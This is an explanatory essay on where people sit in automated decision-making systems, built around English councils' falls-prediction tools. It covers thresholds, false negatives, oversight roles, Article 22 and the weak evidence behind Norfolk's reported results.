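# Human involvement in automated decision-making: which decision is automated and what role people keep

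## Decisions, predictions and the roles people can have

An automated decision-making system is a computational process whose output supports or replaces a human decision. The output can be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or an action. Lenders use such systems to approve credit, employers to sort job applicants, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Some systems learn patterns from past records, while others follow rules that a programmer wrote. Any organisation that installs one has to settle which decision the system is making and what people will still do.

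A council in England might use a program to help prevent falls among older people. The program uses care staff's notes to give each person a score for how likely they are to fall in the coming months. Everyone with a score above a certain figure goes on a list. A call-centre worker phones the people on the list, asks them a set of questions, and offers something that might help, such as an exercise class or a home safety check. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes a real project of this kind. The call-centre worker picks the service, so the council can fairly say that a person decides what help someone gets. But someone with a low score gets no call, and no person chose that outcome for them.

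Adult social care helps people aged 18 or over who struggle with daily activities such as eating, washing or socialising because of an illness or impairment. In England, 152 local councils are responsible for it. They provide some care directly, but more often commission private companies, charities or voluntary organisations to provide it. Care staff keep case notes, which are free-text records of their dealings with each service user (anyone who receives or is known to the services). Councils want to prevent problems such as falls because demand is growing as the population ages and has more illnesses per person, while budgets have shrunk for years and underpaid care workers often leave. Falls harm people's health and add to the costs of both the health service and social care. About 30% of older people living at home fall at least once a year, according to a 2013 figure from NICE, the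 body that issues health and care guidance in England.

### From a prediction to an action

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen. If an 82-year-old man scores 0.4, the program estimates a 40% chance that he will fall within the period. When the scores are well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 people with that score fall. The council can't tell from the score alone what it ought to do for the man.

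A threshold is the score above which the system flags a person. Data alone cannot determine where to set it, because that depends on how bad a missed fall is compared with an unnecessary phone call, and on how many calls the team can make in a week. Someone has to choose, and a supplier's engineer who leaves the default setting unchanged is making that choice.

A decision commits the organisation to treating a person in a particular way, and an action carries the decision out. If the council computed scores for a year and did nothing with them, it would have made predictions but no decisions. It could also change its decisions about several hundred people by lowering the threshold, without changing the model. Any step that can change what happens to a person is a decision point. The falls example has at least three: who is eligible, who gets a call, and which service the caller offers. Eligibility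 is upstream of the call (earlier in the process), and the choice of service is downstream (later).

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a person the system flags who is not at risk, and a false negative is a person at risk whom it does not flag. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 older people. In line with the NICE rate, 300 of them will fall within a year.

| | Will fall | Will not fall | Total |
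|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 140 (false positives) | 320 |
| Unflagged | 120 (false negatives) | 560 | 680 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the tool flags, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 560 out of 700, or 80%. A call-centre worker would care more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are at risk. That is 180 out of 320, or about 56%, so nearly half of the calls go to people who would not have fallen. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this tool is right about 740 people in 1,000, while a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 700.

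Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the council lowers it until sensitivity reaches 80% and specificity drops to 60%, the tool finds 240 of the 300 people who will fall and misses only 60. But it flags 520 people, and the share of them who will fall goes down to 46%.

That share also depends on how common falls are in the group, the base rate:

share truly at risk = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

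If the base rate is 10% instead of 30%, and the 60% and 80% stay the same, the share of calls that go to people who were going to fall drops from 56% to 25%. A supplier's figures from one population can therefore mislead a council whose residents are younger or fitter.

Errors are harder to count in practice than in a table. Someone at high risk may get through the year without falling, either by luck or because the exercise class worked, and she then looks like a false positive. Which error matters more also depends on the use. A needless phone call takes a few minutes and may cause some worry, whereas a weapon that selects the wrong person kills him.

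### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

The error rates don't show how much of the work to hand over. The best-known framework for deciding this comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

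A scale that dates back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978) divides automation into ten levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints it in full. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a short selection, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always informs people afterwards at level 7, only if they ask at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to anyone.

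The level of automation in the falls example varies by stage, so it is best described stage by stage. Staff write the notes by hand, so much of the gathering is human work. The analysis is almost entirely automatic. Selection is partly automatic, since the threshold determines who gets a call and the caller chooses the service. The action, a telephone conversation, is entirely human. If the council replaced the calls with automatic text messages, the action stage would become highly automated and the other three would not change.

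The model's primary criteria for choosing a level of automation are its effects on human performance, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The first effect is on mental workload. A ranked list saves the caller from reading thousands of notes, but a list with fifteen unexplained figures beside each name might add to the load. The second is on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, which suffers if the caller doesn't know why a name is on the list. The third is complacency, which means that people stop checking a system that is usually right. The fourth is skill decay. A care worker who no longer judges fall risk herself may be unable to do it when the program fails. Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action are, and how easily the parts fit together.

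Pooled results from 18 experiments give some support to the worry behind these criteria. Side effects, such as poor performance when the automation failed, were worse at higher degrees of automation. The framework has a weaker record at predicting performance, though. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of studies in realistic simulators of complex process control, report that human factors models had shown little utility in predicting performance there. Call centres and social work teams are even less like the settings where this research began. It seems safest to use the four stages to describe who does what, and to measure the effects on people in the actual workplace.

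Shneiderman instead objects that a single scale from human control to computer control wrongly implies that more of one means less of the other. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than bare hands would. An airbag is also highly automated, but it deploys too fast for anyone to control. He therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes, and wants designers of systems for complex, poorly understood tasks to aim for high levels of both. If he is right, judging how much control people have kept requires looking at what they can do, rather than at the level of automation.

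### What a person can be there to do

A person may decide each case, using the automated score as one piece of evidence among several. For example, a social worker might read the score and the case notes, visit the client at home, and then decide what to offer.

In case-by-case review, a person starts from the system's answer, examining each output before it takes effect and either confirming or overriding it. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

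A supervisor with power to intervene watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, but does not have to handle each case. Other people set rules and thresholds before any case arises. For example, people set the timings of traffic lights, and nobody approves each change from red to green. Someone may also hear appeals, but only after the decision and only from those who complain. An older person who never learns that a list existed will not appeal against being left off it. Someone may also have the authority to stop the system for everybody. This takes seniority and evidence from many cases, since one wrong score seldom shows that a whole tool is faulty. System-level oversight consists of setting, testing, monitoring, correcting and stopping the system as a whole.

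*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes roles by what happens if the person does nothing. She is a gate if no output takes effect without her, and a switch if the output takes effect anyway but she could have prevented or changed it. On the ten-level scale, the division falls between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level 6, where it waits for a veto, though the scale treats this as just one more step. In the falls example, if the reviewer of the list is off sick for a week, nobody gets a call if she is a gate, but everyone on the list does if she is a switch.

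Baum and Laux also sort the switches by timing. Live supervision can change the current decision. Periodic review, such as a weekly audit, can only improve later ones. Setting limits or thresholds in advance shapes which decisions are possible, provided people can inspect the results and revise the settings. A person's role also depends on which decision is being considered. The call-centre worker is a gate for the choice of service but has no part in deciding who gets onto the list.

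A person can be given an oversight role without being able to perform it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. The person needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's public employment services did not meet several of these conditions between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

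### Why "human in the loop" does not tell the roles apart

The usual term for these roles is "human in the loop", but writers define it more or less broadly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which excludes the manager who sets the threshold. They adopt this definition because it matches how regulators think, though they call it misleading. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends "in or on the loop" to people who define requirements, design interfaces, train models, evaluate them, take part in decisions or hold the power to override. This would include an engineer who trained the model and has since left the company.

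The loop metaphor also confuses being informed with being in control. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping a colleague in the loop means telling her things, normally without expecting her to act. In an engineer's control loop, instructions go back to the machinery. A council officer who receives a copy of the falls list every Monday is in the loop in the first sense, but may have no way to change a name on it. The paper uses "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean using such language to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be.

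*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and handles exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. People who approve decisions tend to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high, those who monitor become less vigilant over time, and those who review aggregate performance notice harm to individuals late. The distinction helps a little, but "over the loop" still covers both choosing a threshold and reading last quarter's statistics, and the three positions leave out the person who hears appeals. A person who rubber-stamps decisions also still counts as fully in the loop because, as Baum and Laux observe, someone who must click "approve" every time is a necessary part of the process even if she exercises no judgment.

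Involving a person does not by itself improve the result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two hurt performance when the AI alone was better than the person and helped when it was not.

A human role can be worth keeping for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, carrying accountability and adding friction. A council might have a person telephone older people because they deserve a conversation about their own health. That reason concerns dignity and doesn't give the council grounds to expect that the caller will notice a wrong score.

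## A council's falls-prediction tool: which decision is automated

Between December 2022 and May 2023 Tyler Reinmund, a doctoral student at Oxford, was a participant observer in the adult social services department of an English council, where he joined the team installing the falls program from the opening example. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) report more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators. They do not name the council. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* gives the fullest account of the arguments inside the team, and a 2024 conference paper by Reinmund and colleagues covers the installation.

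An operations consultancy designed and managed the prevention programme, and its subcontractor, a technology company, supplied the software that processes the notes. The council was the client and had the final say, though the other two influenced its decisions. Reinmund and his co-authors disclose that the consultancy paid for part of his doctorate. He mostly spoke to people who were building and running the programme, so his fieldwork is better evidence of what they thought they were automating than of how older people found the calls.

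### From a case note to a phone call

The process runs as follows.

1. Care staff write case notes.
2. Language-processing software searches the notes for "risks". If it finds the word "fall", for example, it records a fall risk for that person.
3. The software collects the results in a "master risk table", which lists the risks recorded for each service user.
4. A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into two groups, takes combinations of these risks and calculates a probability for each person.
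5. The system flags everyone above the threshold.
6. Staff remove people who have died, live in residential care or are under 65.
7. The call centre receives the list. The predictions come as a spreadsheet with each person's details, the probability, and the 15 features that counted most towards it.
8. A caller phones each person, asks a set of predefined questions and allocates them to a service.

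Only the technology company knows exactly how step 2 works, because it treats the software as its intellectual property. The researchers could not tell, for instance, whether a note reading "Not considered to be at risk for fall" would count as a fall risk. An error there would carry through every later step, and a caller could not spot it from the spreadsheet.

The council created the prevention programme and the tool together. Nobody had previously gone through the notes to decide whom to phone, so there is no list drawn up by people to compare with the tool's, and it is harder to say what the council automated.

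### What the score predicts

The outcome that a model learns to predict is its label. Here the label is whether a fall risk will appear in a person's case notes in the next nine months, not whether the person will fall. If the scores are well calibrated, the 82-year-old man's score of 0.4 means there is a 40% chance that the software will find a fall risk in his notes from those nine months.

Two invented cases show how a person's label in the training data can differ from whether they have fallen. A woman who lives alone trips in her kitchen, gets herself up and tells nobody. No note mentions the fall, so she goes into the data as someone with no fall risk. A man who has never fallen has a review, and the social worker writes that he is unsteady and might fall, so he goes into the data as someone with a fall risk.

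Contact with services probably affects the label too. Care staff who see someone every week have about forty chances in nine months to write about falls, compared with one chance if they see the person once. A model trained on this label will partly learn who gets written about, and it could give an isolated person a low score for that reason alone. The council could estimate the problem's size by matching scores against ambulance and hospital records, though those leave out falls that need no treatment.

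Reinmund and colleagues include this kind of gap in a list of eleven "sociotechnical challenges", meaning mismatches between how a machine learning tool functions and how care professionals work. They built the list from 22 long-running studies of other tools, five workshops with 15 practitioners, and the fieldwork. A "mismatched objective" arises when a tool predicts something other than what its users want to know. In child welfare, for example, a case worker may be worried about immediate danger while the tool estimates the long-term chance of another referral. The researchers trace such mismatches to the early stages of a project, when managers choose what the tool will predict with aims like long-term savings in mind.

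The second mismatch is between risk and benefit. The caller needs to know who would gain from an exercise class, and even a perfect prediction of falls would not show that. A very frail person may be almost certain to fall and get nothing from the class, while someone at moderate risk might get a lot.

### Rival answers to "what is the decision?"

The team had to identify the decision because of data protection law. Article 22(1) of the UK GDPR, as it stood at the time, gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether the article applied depended on which step counted as the decision, and *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* records several views on which step that was.

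Team members often reminded each other that the tool does not decide what care anyone gets, because the caller does that on the phone. If the decision is what care to offer, the council needs a person to decide each case in order to protect professional judgement. The callers did choose the service, but they followed predefined questions and had no background in health or social care, although they had done similar work for public health programmes. There was therefore less professional judgement to protect than their role in choosing care suggests.

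A practitioner who worked on data privacy argued several times that the decision was to share the predictions with the call centre. At that point people outside the original care relationship learn that a named person is likely to fall. On this view the concern is privacy, and someone has to work out whether the transfer significantly affects the person and whether the agreements between the organisations cover it. The human role is then to approve or refuse the sharing before the first list goes out. Whoever does this needs to know data protection law and what the spreadsheet contains, but doesn't need to know about any particular person's balance.

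An earlier decision is who is eligible for the programme at all. The researchers point out that the concern then shifts from practitioners' expertise to fair access, and that human control has to move to this earlier stage too. An older person who has never had contact with social care has no case notes, so the tool can't give her a score. Someone needs to check which groups the entry rules leave out, which can't be done by listening to phone calls.

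These answers are compatible descriptions of the process. They matter because each puts a person at a different point in it. A council that hires good callers has addressed the first concern but not the third.

The earlier choices of threshold and label belong on the same list. Someone has to be responsible for the threshold and for the falls missed because of it. The label determines what the programme looks for, so care staff and managers have to help choose it while the tool is still being designed. If they were involved only later, they would be reviewing scores that predict the wrong outcome.

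These steps differ in how many people they affect. If the caller changes her mind, one person gets a safety visit instead of an exercise class. If a manager lowers the threshold, several hundred more people may get a call. If the team retrains the model on hospital records of falls, the whole ranking changes. The steps furthest from the phone call affect the most people, but the council leaves them out when it says that a practitioner decides the care.

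This reasoning, taken far enough, treats everything as a decision, even a care worker's choice of words in a note. No council could put a reviewer at every such point, and it doesn't need to. It can look for the steps where a mistake would affect many people and be hard to notice afterwards, which include choosing the label and setting the threshold.

In practice, choosing whom to call was also not fully separate from choosing what to offer. Reinmund and colleagues saw people on the project try to use the figures for the most important features to work out which service someone should have. But the features were not things a service could change. A past hospital stay, for example, might predict falls well, but an exercise class can't change it. The researchers call this problem "insufficient causal information". If the attempt had succeeded, the tool would have started to influence which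 service people were offered, the one choice that everybody on the team said a person should make.

A tool can also affect a decision less than its design suggests. In one reviewed study, a program generated medical histories for emergency doctors, but the doctors rarely saw them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver the reports. A diagram of that process would have shown automated support at the point of diagnosis, when there was usually none. Someone has to watch people work to find out which decision a tool affects.

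### Profiling in several stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and Veale had analysed the legal side of this problem before the fieldwork began. They use "multi-stage profiling" to mean processes in which automated scores and human judgements follow one another and together determine what happens to someone. Article 22 refers to "a decision", which suggests there is a single moment to examine. They raise five complications, using simplified examples based on real systems.

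The first is that people may be properly involved in most cases while one subset gets purely automated treatment. The second, which the falls team ran into, is where in the process the decision is made. The third is what makes an effect significant. A falls score might lead to a grab rail that prevents a broken hip, or to nothing, and it is unclear whether legal significance should depend on what could have happened to a person or only on what did.

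The other two concern the order of the steps. An early automated step can rule out an outcome that a person could otherwise have chosen later. In the falls project, the threshold limits the caller's choices in this way. Focusing on the last step can also distract from the importance of the earlier ones. Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

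The falls project is a single case, so it shows that these complications occur and not how often.

### Norfolk's programme

Norfolk County Council runs a similar programme and has published figures on it. Reinmund and colleagues do not identify the council they studied, and Norfolk's documents do not mention their fieldwork, so it is best to treat the two programmes as separate cases.

Norfolk County Council had good reason to want fewer falls. Falls led to 4,150 hospital admissions a year in Norfolk, and 40% of care home admissions were related to a fall, according to *Artificial Intelligence The Future of Prevention?*, the council's slides for an online session in November 2023. The council was also short of money. It spent £432 million on adult social care in 2023/24, about £49 million more than planned, according to the Care Quality Commission's *Norfolk County Council*.

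Norfolk had case-note entries for 106,000 residents. Software extracts risks such as poor mobility, bereavement or debt from the notes, and a model identifies combinations of risks associated with falls. People at high risk get a letter and then a call from an NHS team or a local help hub. The caller offers support and follows up twice.

APM's *How AI driven Norfolk project is transforming patient care* describes two pilots that the council ran. The first used only social care records and covered people with a predicted risk of 90% or more. Nick Clinch, the council's director of transformation, said that it could reach only people the council already knew. The second pilot therefore added records from South Norfolk's district council, such as who gets help putting their bins out. The added data addressed the concern about eligibility, which more careful callers could not have done.

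Norfolk County Council's *Nationally recognised AI programme to be rolled out across Norfolk* (August 2025) reports that the pilot involved 1,250 residents and that the county-wide roll-out would approach over 12,000. The Local Government Association's *Proactive prevention in action* gives the larger figure as about 12,080 people, with risks between 58% and 99%. The threshold for getting a call has therefore apparently dropped from 90% to 58%. A woman with a score of 70% would not have been called during the first pilot but would be called now, even if nothing about her had changed. The Local Government Association does not explain why the threshold is 58% or who set it.

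Norfolk County Council's public notices place the decision at the end of the process. The *Adult Social Services privacy notice*, dated July 2023, states that the council makes no automated decisions in these services, although it may use profiling, and that a person always reviews the algorithm's suggestions before anyone acts on them. The *Public Information Notice* goes further, stating that the algorithm "cannot make any decisions". Both statements are reasonable if the decision is what care somebody gets, but they are much harder to defend if it is whom to approach, because the algorithm makes no suggestion about a person with a low score and so staff have nothing to review.

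The first pilot also produced evidence that people at high risk of falling do not always benefit from preventive services. According to the council's slides, staff sometimes offered services to people whose needs were too high for prevention, as one would expect when starting with the people at 90% and above. Some residents were more worried about other things, such as loneliness or a partner's care. In the second phase, the council replaced the scripted questions with a freer conversation and widened the range of services, which gave the caller and the resident more say in the final choice.

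Residents made many of the decisions themselves. The table shows what happened to the people in the first phase. The last figure comes from *Preventing falls in Norfolk*, a case study by the consultancy Newton, and the others come from the council's slides.

| Stage of the first phase | People |
|---|---|
| Contacted | 700 |
| Answered the call | 538 |
| Agreed to a full conversation | 278 |
| Eligible for at least one service | 259 |
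| Accepted at least one referral | 156 |
| Had a service delivered | 70 |

One in ten of the people contacted received a service. That figure may be unreliable, because the council relied on residents to confirm that a service had arrived, and they often weren't sure.

### What the 70 per cent measures

Accounts of Norfolk's tool most often cite a figure of 70%. The Local Government Association reports that the model predicted who was most at risk "with 70 per cent accuracy". The council's slides describe it in one place as "correct up to 70% of the time" and in another as correct in predicting falls "for up to 7/10 people". Newton's case study says, more specifically, that the team tested the model on historical falls data and could predict 7 in every 10 of the people who would have a fall.

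These are different claims. The table shows what each would mean for 1,000 older people, using Norfolk's estimate that a third of people over 65 fall each year.

| What 70% could mean | Result for 1,000 people, 333 of whom fall | What a tool with no skill would score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that are right | Right about 700 people | 67%, by flagging nobody |
| Sensitivity: share of those who fall whom the tool flags | Flags 233 of the 333 | 70%, by flagging 700 people at random |
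| Positive predictive value: share of flagged people who fall | 7 in 10 calls go to someone who will fall | 33%, by flagging at random |

Newton's wording describes sensitivity, and it is the only version that states which people the 70% is a share of. Most likely, one result lost its denominator as people repeated it and became "accuracy". Sensitivity means little without the number of people the tool flagged to reach it. Catching 70% of falls by phoning a fifth of older residents would be impressive, but doing so by phoning two-thirds of them would be barely better than choosing people at random. None of these accounts gives the false positive rate.

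A 90% threshold will also identify fewer of the people who fall than a 58% threshold, so a single figure can't describe both the first pilot and the roll-out. The result also depends on what counts as a fall. According to the slides, the model works by "picking out those who have had falls using case notes", which suggests that the 70% refers to recorded falls.

As further evidence that the model works, the slides report that 259 of the 278 people who had a full conversation (93%) were eligible for at least one service. But the services ranged from exercise classes to befriending and home safety visits, so a large share of older people might have qualified for something. To know whether the model helped, the council would need the same percentage for people the model had not flagged.

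### Language models and the wording of notes

The Local Government Association says Norfolk's platform uses large language models to extract people's strengths and risks from case notes. This adds another choice earlier in the process, because language models can turn the same notes into different accounts.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with the records of 617 older people from a London council. Rickman made a second version of each record, changing only the person's gender, and had several models summarise both. Two were from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma), and two were older models used for comparison. Because the paired records were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model's treatment of gender.

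Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the study's measures, while Gemma showed the largest differences. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language, while its summaries of women played down their needs more often. In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man living alone was described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, while a woman with an otherwise identical record was described as independent despite her limitations.

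Rickman tested summaries. A tool that extracts risks for a classifier might behave differently, and so might newer models. His study does not show that Norfolk's tool treats women unfairly. But if extraction went wrong in the same way, a woman could get a lower score than a man with the same history, and the people at the end of the process would see no sign of it. The result for Llama 3 is encouraging because it means a council can avoid the problem by testing models on its own records before choosing one. It also means the choice of model can affect who gets a call, and the council may well have left that choice to its supplier.

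### Fewer fractures, but compared with whom?

The Local Government Association reports that the fracture rate among people in Norfolk who received interventions dropped from 4.2% to 0.5%. It compares the same people before and after, describes no control group, and does not say how many people there were or how long each period lasted. In a group of 200, the drop would be from about eight people with a fracture to one.

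A before-and-after comparison is especially weak here because the tool selects people partly on their recent history. According to APM, the risk factors in Norfolk's model include previous falls and recent hospital admissions, so somebody who has just broken a hip is more likely to be on the list. This is partly why the group starts with an unusually high fracture rate, which would probably drop afterwards even if nobody phoned them, an effect known as regression to the mean.

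The size of the drop, nearly 90%, is another reason for doubt. The council expected falls prevention to stop only 30% to 35% of serious falls, according to its own slides. In a randomised trial of 9,803 people aged 70 or over in general practice, screening them by questionnaire and offering exercise or a fuller falls assessment to those at higher risk did not reduce fractures compared with posting them advice. Norfolk selects people differently and offers other services, so its programme could do better, but a drop in fractures without a control group isn't enough to show that it has.

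Newton reports that weekly care costs fell by £175 for people who received an intervention, compared with people outside the pilot, and estimates that reaching all adults at risk could save up to £5.8 million across health and social care. But residents chose whether to take part. The council's slides show that 62% of those who did not engage in a call had care packages costing less than £175 a week, and the council suggests that people with less support were less likely to engage. Larger care packages have more room for costs to fall, so a difference like this could appear even if the programme had no effect.

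The early follow-up calls have similar limits. Everyone reached reported no recent falls since the intervention, 71% thought the support was beneficial, and average fear of falling dropped from 2.8 to 2.4. These answers come only from people who accepted help and then answered a follow-up call, some perhaps only weeks later. They are a good sign that residents liked the service, which matters in itself.

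The council could use the roll-out to test, at little extra cost, whether the calls and services prevent fractures. It can't phone 12,000 people in one week, so most of them will have to wait. If it phoned them in random order, those still waiting would form a fair control group, and nobody would lose a service they would otherwise have had. Testing the tool would require a second comparison, with people chosen by a simple rule such as age and a previous fall. If that rule did as well, the council would have little need for the model, even if the service itself was good.

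## The same council tool: whose cases people check

The falls team also had to decide what people would check before the phone calls began. Article 22(1) at the time required more than token human involvement in significant decisions, and team members disagreed about how much checking was proportionate. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes two options they considered.

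In the first, a practitioner at the council would read the case notes of each person the tool flagged and confirm or reject its result. In the second, staff would use Excel to check the list of flagged people against exclusion criteria and remove anyone who had died or lived in a care home. The programme used the second kind of check, and nobody read the case notes.

### Why the team did not read the notes

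The team thought it would be "disproportionate" for a practitioner to read the notes, because they had bought the tool to go through thousands of them. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* accepts this and suggests that software built for the purpose could have done the checking better. It also recommends that organisations sometimes decide what form human control should take while they are designing a system, rather than after the service exists.

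The council could run a second program on everybody's notes at little cost. But it would miss any fall that nobody wrote down, and someone would have to check it too.

Someone who reads a case could consider things the model leaves out. *A Human-Centered Approach to Aligning Risk Constructs in Machine Learning* (Reinmund, 2023) draws on the same fieldwork to compare the concept of risk built into the model with the one social care practitioners learn. Practitioners learn that a risk depends on a person's surroundings, what that person regards as a risk, and what anyone proposes to do about it. The model treats a given risk as the same for everyone and doesn't include the person's own view. A practitioner might read that a woman with poor mobility lives with a daughter who is home all day, and judge her risk differently.

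Still, the notes contain only some of this, and the caller can ask about the rest. The phone call is already a human check on every flagged person, and that person takes part in it. This seems a better reason not to read the notes first than the one the team gave. The extra work could also have led staff to work around the tool or use it less, as Reinmund and colleagues found in their review of other tools.

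### Both routes check only the people on the list

Either route can take names off the list, but neither can add one, so both can correct only false positives. The spreadsheet check hardly does even that, because staff use it to apply the entry rules, not to test the tool's predictions. For example, they remove a care home resident because she isn't eligible, even though the tool may be right that she is very likely to fall.

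Nobody checks the cases of people the tool doesn't flag. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* reads Article 22 as giving them the same claim to active human involvement as flagged people, finds this infeasible when a tool scores thousands of people, and leaves the problem open. People who aren't flagged are an example of the purely automated subset that Binns and Veale describe in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, and in the falls programme they could easily be the majority.

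The council assessed the tool's risks. It filled in the government's template for describing algorithmic tools, with help from the technology company, after the tool was built but before anyone used it. It also carried out data protection impact assessments. Yet neither the council's risk assessment nor the company's own analyses drew attention to false negatives. One likely reason is that false positives are easier to notice. A fit 70-year-old who gets an unnecessary call can tell the caller, but someone the tool wrongly misses gets no call to respond to.

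### What each kind of checking would cost

Some invented numbers help to compare the options. A council has 10,000 service users, of whom 3,000 will fall during the period the tool covers. The tool has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, so it flags 3,500 people, of whom 2,100 will fall and 1,400 will not. The 6,500 unflagged people include 900 who will fall, or about one in seven.

If reading one person's notes takes 15 minutes, reading everyone's takes 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Reading only the flagged people's notes takes 875 hours, or about half a year. A large council could afford either, so cost alone doesn't rule out full review at this scale. Cost comes closer to ruling it out in Norfolk, where 106,000 residents had case-note entries. Reading all of those once would occupy about 16 people for a year, and the work would start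 again whenever the tool produced new scores.

The results depend on how accurate the reader is. Suppose she removes half of the flagged people who would not fall and, by mistake, one in ten of those who would. Among the unflagged people, she adds half of those who would fall and, by mistake, one in ten of those who would not. Suppose also that each phone call takes 20 minutes, and that a lower threshold would raise sensitivity to 85% and cut specificity to 60%.

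| Option | People called | Hours of reading and calling | Will fall but get no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool's list as it is | 3,500 | 1,167 | 900 |
| Read everyone's notes | 3,600 | 3,700 | 660 |
| Read the notes of the flagged | 2,590 | 1,738 | 1,110 |
| Read a random 300 of the unflagged | 3,547 | 1,257 | 879 |
| Lower the threshold | 5,350 | 1,783 | 450 |

Having someone read flagged people's notes increases the number of people missed from 900 to 1,110. The reader can only remove names, so she can't reduce that number, and she adds to it whenever she removes someone who will fall. The share of calls that go to someone who will fall rises from 60% to 73%, but she spends 875 hours to save about 300 hours of phone calls. Her work would save as much time as it takes only if each avoided call would have used nearly an hour of somebody's time.

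Having a person review the cases first could be well worth it where a false positive does more harm. If the people on the list faced a fraud investigation instead of the offer of an exercise class, the council should want someone to read each file first, even if that meant missing a few cases of fraud. The team's choice was reasonable because an unneeded call about falls does little harm.

Lowering the threshold takes about as many hours as reading flagged people's notes, and leaves fewer than half as many people without a call. About one in four of the extra calls reaches someone who will fall, compared with one in seven if the callers chose unflagged people at random. The table leaves out the extra exercise classes and home visits the council would have to pay for. The advantage also depends on the tool ranking people sensibly below the old threshold, which the council would have to test.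 Someone the notes barely mention may score so low that no affordable threshold would include her.

Full review is the only form of reading in the table that substantially reduces the number of missed people. Lowering the threshold reduces it further and takes less than half the time. A more skilful reader would narrow the gap, but to match the lower threshold she would have to find nearly three-quarters of the missed people, assuming she still dropped one in ten of the flagged people who will fall.

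### Sampling the unflagged

Reading 300 sets of notes takes 75 hours and helps very few people directly, but it lets the council estimate how many people the tool misses, which none of the checks on flagged people can do. In a random sample of 300 of the 6,500 unflagged people, about 41 should be people who will fall. That scales up to about 900 in the whole group, with a 95% margin of roughly 250 either way. The estimate is rough, but the council could use it to tell whether the tool misses a third of the people who fall or most of them.

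A reader can't tell from the notes who will fall. The reader in the example would pick out 47 people from the sample, but 26 of them would not fall, and she would miss about 20 who would, so her total would be close to the true number only by luck. It is safer to wait until the period ends, ask all 300 people whether they fell, and check their answers against hospital and ambulance records. The result comes late, and some people forget falls or prefer not to mention them, but this method doesn't depend on anyone's ability to predict falls. If a reader comes across someone in obvious danger in the meantime, the council should phone that person.

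A random sample provides little information about small groups. If people with hardly any case notes make up 5% of those the tool didn't flag, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, of whom perhaps two or three will fall. A council that suspects the tool is missing isolated people needs to sample extra cases from that group, then give those cases less weight when calculating the overall figure.

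The spreadsheet that goes to the call centre lists only flagged people, so someone has to prepare for these checks by making sure the council also keeps the low scores, with their dates. Such preparation can easily come late. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) describes how the London borough of Barking and Dagenham introduced a system that combined data from several services and predicted events such as homelessness. When the institute's researchers observed the borough in 2020, it was still developing its evaluation tools after staff had started using the system. Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold or retrain the model when the sample gives a bad result. Otherwise, the council will know about the missed people and still not reach them.

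### Ways into the service that do not need a score

If an older woman falls in her kitchen and tells nobody, no one reading her notes will learn of it. She could ask for help herself if the service accepted self-referrals. If one in five of the 900 missed people did so, the council would reach 180 of them without changing the tool. Self-referral also fits the practitioners' view, as Reinmund describes it, that people should have a say in what counts as a risk to them.

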